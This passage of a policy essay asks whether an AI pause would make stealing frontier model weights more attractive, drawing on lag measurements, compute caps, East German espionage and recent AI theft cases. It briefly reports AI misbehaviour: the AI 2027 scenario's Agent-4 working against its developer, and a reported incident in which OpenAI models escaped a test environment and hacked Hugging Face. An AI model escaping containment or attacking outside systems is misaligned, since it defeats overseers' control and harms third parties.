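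But experiments also need chips. The previous section's hidden project made only 3.6 months of progress in a 36-month freeze. If the stolen model speeds up the project by 50 percent, that rises to 5.4 months. If it triples the speed, the project makes 10.8 months of progress, enough for a thief that began seven months behind to pass the frozen frontier even if it started from its own models. A treaty that bans research therefore takes away most of this motive as long as the stolen model is only a moderately good researcher and hidden chips stay scarce.

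### If the thief can steal again

In a race, a thief with lasting access can replace its copy whenever a better model appears. Three years of perfect, continuous access would earn it as much as a single theft earns during a 36-month freeze. So while a freeze lasts, it does not raise the payoff for a country that already has a permanent spy who can copy the weights at will.

Such access is probably rare. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence has been inside OpenBrain for years and routinely takes algorithmic secrets. The weights are a much harder target, and China's hackers think they may be able to take them only once. Its leaders consider stealing Agent-1 but wait for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain improves its security in the meantime. They take Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain notices, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. Six months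 later, some Chinese officials want to try again, perhaps by getting into a data centre in person.

A freeze would settle the question of when to steal, because the thief then loses by waiting unless it expects its access to improve.

During a race, a thief that takes a fresh copy every seven months needs between four and five thefts to match a single theft at the start of a 12-month freeze. If each theft carries the same risk of losing access, the thief needs about a 77 percent chance of keeping access each time to expect that many. Whether a freeze raises the payoff of theft therefore depends on how often victims notice. A thief that expects to be locked out after the first attempt has a strong reason to prefer a freeze, while one that can steal repeatedly without being noticed has little.

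### If open models are nearly as good

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the lead a thief gains is at most the gap between the stolen model and the best open one. If that gap is two months, the theft is worth 2 lead-months in a race and 26 at the start of a 12-month freeze. That is 13 times as much, but still about what a developer seven months behind would gain from a theft in a race. Banerjee's doubts about the worth of stolen weights apply more strongly here than the 13-fold increase suggests.

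How long the two-month gap would last depends on what the treaty lets open developers do. If they could train up to the frozen frontier, they would reach it in two months, and the stolen copy would again be worth only 2 lead-months. If they had to stop at their current level, or if governments banned the release of strong weights, the gap would last as long as the treaty.

Open developers can also distil only the models they can query. During a freeze they could keep learning from the best released models, if the treaty allowed it, but not from models that companies keep internal. danielms (2026), who works at a company that serves open-weight models, writes in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the frontier companies' internal models are far ahead of open-weight models in AI research and general ability, and that the gap is probably widening. In the newsletter post *AI*,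 Parekh (2026) relays an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models.

If the companies hold those models back, the gap grows between the models people without access can use and the models a thief could take. Open weights then make it less worthwhile to steal a model that is already on sale, but they do little to reduce the payoff of stealing an unreleased one. A freeze on releases as well as training would preserve that gap. Buyers and attackers would also remain. Thiergart expects other countries with strong hacking units to have reasons to attack even if China has caught up.

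### If the thief lacks chips

A thief with few chips cannot do much with a stolen model that can do AI research. In *AI 2027*, China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power when it is running Agent-2, and its project still advances at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips. danielms similarly argues that smaller laboratories could not use open models to set off rapid self-improvement, because research and training need so much computation.

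Other uses cost much less. Parekh describes a 36-hour research run inside a frontier laboratory that used 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,250 at the highest list prices. At that rate, an intelligence service could spend about $30 million to run a hundred such jobs at once for a year, looking for flaws in other countries' software.

A freeze may also ease the chip shortage for a state that signs it. In a race, a country with few chips must divide them between training new models and running the ones it has. Under a freeze, the training chips are idle, and the state can use them to run the stolen model unless inspectors monitor inference too. So chip limits lower the payoff of theft in both cases, but they may lower it less under a treaty.

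### Fear of theft as a reason not to pause

The possibility of theft can also affect whether anyone agrees to pause. A leader can pause alone without falling behind for about as long as its lead lasts. If a rival steals its best model, the leader loses much of that lead, and pausing becomes far more dangerous for it.

*AI 2027* shows how this might happen. In the story, Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to compromise about 25 OpenBrain servers, extract the encryption keys, and take about 4 percent of Agent-2 from each, all in less than two hours. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese project, but they do no serious immediate damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Seven months later, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks to shelve it. The company's leaders are interested,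 but the evidence is circumstantial, and with DeepCent two months behind, they worry that stopping alone could give China the lead. According to the *AI 2027* summary page, the theft "worsens competitive pressures" by shortening the American lead.

In the scenario, China is falling behind by August 2027 and fears losing the race, so it is interested in a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. One reason this is plausible, which the scenario does not develop, is that a follower that has just stolen the leader's model gains a great deal from a freeze. The freeze would make the follower's temporary equality last, while the leader would give up its best way of pulling ahead again. A theft may therefore make the follower more interested in a treaty and the leader less, and the leader may see an offer from the follower as part of the theft.

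A scenario can show that a series of events is plausible as a whole, and writing one forces people to put numbers on things they usually leave vague, such as how much a stolen model speeds up research. It can't show how likely the events are, because the writers chose each of them. The AI 2027 scenario also assumes fast progress. One contributor, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, put it at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, and in July 2025 the team moved its median date for superhuman AI programmers a year and a half later.

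The two endings of *AI 2027*, which both follow the same theft, are even weaker evidence. In one, OpenBrain races on and its AI kills everyone. In the other, OpenBrain returns to a safer design, and the United States pools its computing power and stays ahead of China because it has more chips. Taken literally, the second ending implies that a leader can slow down even after a theft, but Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, considers only the racing ending realistic and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other.

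The scenario has nevertheless reached people who would have to decide on a pause. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI were getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause.

Critics of the 2026 slowdown proposals share that worry. Thiessen (2026), in the *Washington Post* column *The AI danger that matters most?*, argues that a freeze would give Beijing the advantage. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who believes that a country whose AI improves itself could build a lead that nobody can ever close. Leavy (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow down while keeping export controls on chips,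 but he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

*The Perils of Pausing AI* (Washington Free Beacon, 2026) compares a pause to unilateral disarmament. It points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised five, and credits American security guarantees with restraining most of the others. This history is a reason to doubt that states would keep an AI treaty, but it does little to show whether stealing model weights would be worthwhile if they did.

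Critics who say a pause would give China the lead are mostly describing a pause that does not bind China. In that case China catches up by itself, and the payoff of theft rises little or not at all. If China also stops, the payoff of theft rises a lot, but the claim that a pause gives China the lead is much weaker. A critic therefore can't argue at full strength that the same treaty would both give China the lead and make theft much more valuable. Both concerns apply if China signs a treaty and then breaks it, since theft would be one of the easier ways to cheat.

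Widening the American lead over China, which many critics of a pause prefer, also makes theft more attractive. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading chip controls and distilling American models. Without a pause, widening the lag from 7 months to 24 would raise the value of a theft from 24.5 lead-months to 288, slightly more than the 276.5 it would reach under a 36-month freeze with a 7-month lag. The objection that a pause rewards theft therefore applies to a large lead too.

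Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety concerns affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. This may well be right about ordinary safety rules, but the argument does not obviously extend to a halt of several years by the United States alone, which would be a much larger change.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from weak security. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a LessWrong post, gives the danger that somebody will steal frontier weights as one reason for a moratorium. Harjas would keep the companies from pushing the frontier until they are secure. The disagreement is largely about timing. Before anyone has built an automated researcher, the risk of theft is a reason to stop, because the leader could not keep such a model to itself. Once the model exists and a rival has a copy, the leader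 could not stop alone for long without falling behind. It would need an agreement that also binds the thief, who may be glad to sign one.

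## Measurements of how fast frontier models lose their lead

The seven-month lag used so far is an average over nearly three years, and most newer estimates are shorter. The payoff of theft also depends on how fast AI improves in a race and on how much of that improvement a treaty lets continue.

### How far followers trail the leaders

The seven-month figure comes from Luke Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The analysis compares American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Emberson took the best Chinese score so far and counted back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within a point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14 months.

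In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so the gap was eight months. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a follower passes the next American model, so the figure for any one date depends partly on luck.

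Newer estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months.

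*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open models as the number of days since closed models reached the same scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete and finds a lag of 4.4 months.

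For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of 6 to 7 months as of 16 October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI built the index behind that figure from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported a slightly shorter lag in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of almost seven months. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such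 simulations. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It also warned that open models might not soon match the large jumps it saw in April 2026 from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and likewise rated its hacking ability on par with Opus 4.6. But it rated the model's overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI's tests therefore show a shorter lag in cybersecurity than overall, while Epoch AI's figures show the opposite, so it isn't clear which is longer.

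These estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and use different tests. Emberson's average includes 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese developers were furthest behind, while Raschka's figure is for a single day just after the release of strong open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes every benchmark as "a product of a particular era." When a benchmark is old enough that the leaders score nearly full marks, followers look closer than they are.

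A lag measured in months also shrinks when the frontier speeds up, even if the gap in ability stays the same. Suppose a follower trails the leader by an amount of progress that used to take the leader seven months. If the leader has since doubled its pace, the measured lag falls to three and a half months. This effect may explain part of the narrowing since 2023.

A reasonable range for a Chinese developer's public lag is three to seven months. A 12-month freeze multiplies the payoff of theft by nine at a three-month lag and by 4.4 at a seven-month lag. Most other countries are much further behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted, the next developer would take a couple of years to catch up.

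### What unreleased models add

All of these figures compare released models. Edwards and Emberson acknowledge that laboratories hold back their strongest ones, so the true gap is probably larger than the one they measure.

The correction also depends on how long the follower waits to release its models. The lag between two developers' best internal models is the lag between their released models, plus the time the leader waits before releasing, minus the time the follower waits. If the leader waits three months and the follower one, a public lag of four months means an internal lag of six. A Chinese company trying to win users by publishing its weights probably doesn't wait long.

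Internal models are also the ones that help most with research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that the company's internal models speed up their work about 12-fold. Such self-reports tend to be unreliable, but Cotra's own rough estimate, based on the overall pace of progress, is about tenfold.

### How fast a stolen copy ages in a race

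The best evidence on the current pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models. The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

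The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

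Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders can't easily check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

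Other measurements also point to faster progress, but by differing amounts. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improve two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but found no acceleration on a fourth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Mozilla's later fit to METR's data gives a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, or growth of about 4.5-fold a year.

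A freeze multiplies the payoff of theft by more when models improve faster. At the old pace, a theft by a follower seven months behind was worth 24.5 lead-months. If everyone's models now improve twice as fast, the follower's own models match the stolen one in three and a half months, and the theft is worth about 12 lead-months, measured at the old pace. A 12-month freeze adds 84 lead-months in either case, so it multiplies the payoff by 7.9 instead of 4.4. If models improve 1.4 times as fast, METR's lower figure, the multiple is 5.8.

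But METR measured Anthropic, and a stolen model loses its value as the thief's own models improve. If Chinese developers have not sped up, a stolen model stays ahead of theirs for as long as it used to. The evidence on this is mixed. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag rose from three months to four between late 2025 and early 2026, which is consistent with the closed laboratories pulling away. Mozilla found that open models were catching up, with their task lengths doubling every 3.9 months. If the open and closed trends both continued, open models would draw level in about 11 months. Mozilla also observes that the gap resets with every release cycle, which is a good reason not to extend either trend that far.

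A stolen model falls behind newer models on cost as well as ability. On the tasks in AISI's tests that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. The difference was far wider between Opus 4.5, at $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 28 cents. V4-Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5 and did about as well on the short tasks.

These are list prices, which include the developer's margin, so a thief would pay less than $15.17 to run Opus 4.6 on its own chips. Still, a thief with few chips would have good reason to replace a stolen model with a newer, cheaper one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A freeze would stop the savings from new models. Better chips and better software for running models would still cut costs, but they would also make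 the stolen copy cheaper to run.

### How soon legal training catches up under a cap

Under a compute cap, how fast the thief catches up depends on how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls. The usual estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which gathered more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, falling nearly threefold each year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months.

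Suppose somebody steals a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and a treaty then caps new training at 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft. Developers at the cap can use only a hundredth of the computation, so their methods must become a hundred times more efficient to match the stolen model. If efficiency triples each year, that takes log(100)/log(3), or about 4.2 years. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, they need only a tenfold improvement, which takes about 2.1 years. If research stops as well, models trained legally never catch up. MIRI expects that models trained at the cap would otherwise keep getting more capable, so its draft also restricts research.

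The data in Ho and colleagues' study end before reasoning models appeared, but Epoch AI's table of models allows a rough check on later years. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 and scores 125.8 on the ECI. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B took about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 130.7. Gemma thus scores somewhat higher with about a ninth of the training computation, a reduction of about threefold a year.

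Another pair of models in the same table suggests a much faster decline in the training compute needed. Grok 3, which the American company xAI announced in February 2025, took about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and scores 138.7. In July, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 73 times less, and scores 145.3. At threefold a year, a 73-fold reduction would take nearly four years, but this one took five months.

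The comparison exaggerates the speed of progress. Alibaba's model was a reasoning model and this version of Grok 3 was not, so the comparison includes a one-off gain from reasoning. Alibaba may also have learned from other companies' models, and xAI may have used its computation less efficiently than its competitors did. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the training computation, according to more speculative estimates by Epoch AI. A stolen model's FLOP count is therefore a poor guide to how long it would stay ahead, which depends on how good it is compared with the best model anyone can train under the cap.

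Cotra's analysis of the METR report implies that methods are now improving faster than in the years Ho and colleagues studied. She treats capability as the product of training computation and "compute multipliers", meaning better methods. If AI has doubled the overall pace while computation grows as before, the multipliers must be growing more than twice as fast, and she suggests 2.5 to 3 times. At that rate, a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability would become a 16- to 27-fold fall.

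| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of Ho and colleagues' range) | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Threefold (their central estimate, rounded) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of their range) | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 16- to 27-fold (from Cotra's estimate) | 0.7 to 0.8 years | 1.4 to 1.7 years |
| None, because research stops | Never | Never |

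All of these rates were measured while companies were racing, because nobody has observed a freeze or a binding cap at the frontier. Progress under either could be slower. A low cap would forbid some of the large experiments researchers use to test new methods, and Cotra expects each improvement to be harder to find than the last, so that even a constant pace would need ever more research effort. Progress could also be faster, since companies that can't train bigger models might move their best people to efficiency work.

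How fast a frontier model loses its lead during a pause depends heavily on whether the treaty limits the chips used for research as well as those used for training runs. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) puts the share below half in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that a company whose researchers work faster would also give them more chips for experiments. In his model, the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. By that formula, a treaty that cut research computing to a tenth and changed nothing else would slow progress to about 35 percent of its previous speed. Cotra's 16- to 27-fold would fall to roughly threefold.

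A cap may also leave developers room to improve models without a new large training run. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows the long initial run. If a treaty counted only new computation, developers could keep improving models they had trained before it. The thief's own models would then start catching up with the stolen copy immediately, although the thief could also post-train the copy.

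Without that loophole, a low cap behaves like a full freeze at first. In a race, training computation has grown about fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, or 15-fold together, so a seven-month lag is a factor of about five. A thief seven months behind a 10^26 FLOP model already has the equivalent of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, legal training needs about 33 months of efficiency gains alone to beat that model, and the thief's own models would not improve until then. After that, they improve at about 0.4 of race speed. The theft is worth about 292 lead-months in total, 12 times its value in a race and slightly more than with a 36-month freeze. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, it is worth about 116 lead-months, or 4.7 times its value in a race.

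That estimate is probably too high for a Chinese thief. The Chinese developer Moonshot used only about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which was close to the best Chinese models at the end of 2025. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer with a similar model would have to wait about 16 months, not 33, before it could legally train a better one. The theft would then be worth about 170 lead-months, or seven times the race value. The earlier estimate of 3.3 times assumed a cap that slows everyone to 0.3 of race speed from the first day, which fits a cap set close to the size of current training runs.

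## What recorded espionage shows about the value of stolen technology

All of these estimates assume that a stolen model loses value as the thief's own work catches up. Past espionage allows a partial check of this assumption, because states have stolen technology that was still advancing. The best evidence comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service kept a database of what its informants in the West sent home. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry.

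### What East Germany gained by spying

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, recorded each piece of scientific or technical information from the West with its arrival date, source and keywords. The database, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989 and identifies 2,968 informants. At least half of the informants delivered four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344. The department responsible had only about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988.

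The working paper that preceded the article, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), explains the method. They used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industrial sectors. About two thirds of the items they could place concerned computers and electronics. They then calculated each sector's total factor productivity, or how much it produced from a given amount of labour and capital, in East and West Germany. The gap between the two figures is the West German lead in that sector.

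They then tested whether that gap narrowed more in sectors on which the Stasi had recently collected more information. In simplified form, their equation is

change in the gap over the next three years = ρ × S + η × R − θ × (current gap) + sector and year effects

S is the number of items that arrived in the previous three years per million euros of the sector's output. R, which stands in for ordinary research, is the difference between West and East German patent applications, also per million euros. The gap is measured in logarithms. Glitz and Meyersson estimated ρ at −0.049. One standard deviation of S is 1.4 items, so a sector with that much more stolen information narrowed its gap by about 6.9 percentage points more over three years.

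Spying and productivity could move together for other reasons. A West German breakthrough would widen the productivity gap and give spies more to steal, and the Stasi may have concentrated on sectors it expected to fall behind. So the two economists made two more estimates, one using only the information they would expect from informants already active in 1970, and the other using the drop in information after productive informants stopped reporting, in many cases probably because they had retired or changed jobs. Both were larger than the main estimate, but the differences were not statistically significant. The stolen information also had no clear effect on West Germany's lead over other developed countries, which never received it.

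The published article concludes that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The working paper put the West German lead in 1989 at 189 percent and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without the spying, which would lower the same ratio by only about 2 percent. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024) cites the published article for a 9.5 percent rise in East German productivity.

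In computers and electronics, the working paper estimated that West Germany's productivity lead would have been 562 percent without the espionage, instead of 416 percent. The Stasi collected more about this sector than about any other, but East German productivity in it was still only about a fifth of West Germany's at the end of the 1980s.

Stealing also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. East German patent applications fell in sectors that received more stolen information. Stealing is "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader", Meyersson said in remarks quoted by the security news site OODA Loop. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the high-technology spying ultimately a failure, because its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that the spying hurt East German research but consider it a success overall.

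### Whether the stolen information aged

The study cannot show how quickly stolen information lost its value. In its equation, knowledge barely depreciates, whether a country steals it or discovers it. This simplifying assumption is common in productivity research, but it rules out rapid depreciation, the effect that matters most for model weights.

In Glitz and Meyersson's study, the benefits came slowly. When they used one-year periods instead of three-year ones, the estimated effect shrank from −0.049 to −0.031. An East German factory had to understand the documents, obtain or build the equipment and learn to use it. By 1970 East German engineers had reverse-engineered Western computers such as the IBM 360, a 1960s mainframe, and in 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

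Orders also took time to fill. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for "documents and samples of the 1-megabit chip". The deliveries came between May and September 1988, and the database records them as only partly fulfilling the order. By then the most advanced chipmakers had moved beyond that chip. A thief with stolen weights and enough chips can use the model at once. In a race, though, the model's value also starts to fall at once, whereas East German industry could use a production process for years.

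Two other findings fit the argument about weights better. A few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and a frontier model would be an extreme case of such an item. The returns were largest in sectors already close to the West German frontier, and a freeze also multiplies the payoff of theft most for a close follower.

East Germany's reasons for spying may be the best guide to how a pause would affect the incentive to steal model weights. Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the Eastern bloc, and Glitz and Meyersson describe the spying as largely a response to that embargo. The number of items the Stasi received was falling until 1979, then rose as the embargo tightened, reaching 15,658 in 1988, nearly twice the yearly average. The embargo was probably not the only cause, since East Germany was also trying to build its own computer industry. But a state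 that cannot get a technology legally has more reason to steal it, and a treaty that forbids a lagging state to train a better model would likewise give it more reason to steal one.

West German industry kept improving, so East Germany had to keep stealing to stay the same distance behind. A full freeze, by contrast, would stop the leader from improving, and there is no historical data on what theft is worth in that case.

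### The Google engineer

The record for AI is much thinner. The best-documented case is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he took thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology for the benefit of China.

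Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a federal judge threw out part of the conviction in August. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* explains that Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions but overturned the espionage part because he found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

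Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

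The evidence that Ding stole from Google is strong, but prosecutors could not prove in court that he did so for a state, even with a named suspect and the stolen files. This bears on q, the chance of tracing the thief, in the earlier formula for when theft is worthwhile. Treaty inspectors who found a stolen model in use would probably start with less evidence, though they might also need less proof. The October sanctions show that a government can punish foreign entities without meeting the standard of a criminal trial.

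Ding took secrets about AI supercomputing. In a race, such knowledge should keep its value longer than any one model, because it helps its owner train and run many generations of models. Under a full freeze, part of it would go unused until training resumed.

### Breaches at OpenAI

In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's products and technologies, the *New York Times* reported in July 2024. The intruder took details of how OpenAI designs its AI but is thought not to have reached training data, algorithms, results or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public. CryptoSlate reported that OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no links to a foreign government,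 and that they did not tell the FBI.

That attribution is weak, because it comes only from the company and no law enforcement agency investigated at the time. The delay in disclosure is more informative, since the public learned of the breach about 15 months after OpenAI's staff did. If a thief seven months behind had stolen a model in April 2023 and the victim had kept quiet for as long, the copy would have been useless to the thief for eight months before the public found out. In a freeze of two or three years, it would still have been one of the best models in the world at that point.

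OpenAI's best-known security incident of July 2026 was caused by its own models, not by espionage. *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (ABC News, 2026) reports that two models got out of the environment where OpenAI was testing their capabilities and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the incident, and Fortune (2026) called the incident the first significant hack by an autonomous AI. A week after its first statement, OpenAI gave details of a wider breach. *OpenAI details wider security breach after Hugging Face incident* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes that breach and the company's plans for stronger monitoring of future tests.

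This attribution is the firmest of any AI case because the company blamed its own systems. But no outsider was trying to steal anything, so the incident is no evidence of what thieves want. It is more relevant to another risk Banerjee lists, that a misaligned model could copy itself out.

Outsiders breached some OpenAI employees' devices earlier in 2026 in a large attack on a public software library. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*, the company isolated the affected systems, replaced credentials and temporarily restricted its software release process.

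### Copying through outputs

American developers say Chinese companies have copied their models on a large scale by distillation. The fullest figures come from disclosures in February 2026, summarised in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these and focused on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek mainly wanted help with reasoning and grading its own model's answers. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

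The accusations became more official during the year. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called the practice "systematic industrial espionage". After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding the watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection (Fedasiuk). Several American agencies issued a joint advisory in September. Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

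China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too. It also promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run *Global Times*. In July, Beijing had already accused American companies of training their models on the outputs of Chinese ones, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The charge of hypocrisy has some merit, and Just Security concedes that American laboratories trained on data scraped from the internet, perhaps sometimes unlawfully.

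Some independent researchers also doubted the case against Moonshot. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes several who saw no evidence of distillation and pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

The evidence for the allegations is fairly strong on who did the copying but weak on how much it helped. Three American developers reported similar activity, and a developer can see which accounts query its models and what they ask. But these companies compete with the Chinese ones, two of them have asked for government help, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. The developers also cannot see what a Chinese company did with the outputs during training. Just Security accepts that the capability gained from any campaign is hard to measure from outside.

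In a race, a model's outputs have an important advantage over a stolen file, because the copier can start again with each better model the American company releases. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported in November that this use of American models was spreading and could undercut the restrictions on chip sales to China.

Cutting off that supply could make weights more attractive to steal, even without a pause. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release brought as much progress as before, Moonshot's models would improve at half their old speed. A stolen model seven months ahead would then stay ahead for 14 months instead of seven,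 and the theft would be worth 49 lead-months instead of 24.5. Losing overseas chips would also make a large stolen model harder to run, which would offset some of that gain.

### No confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state

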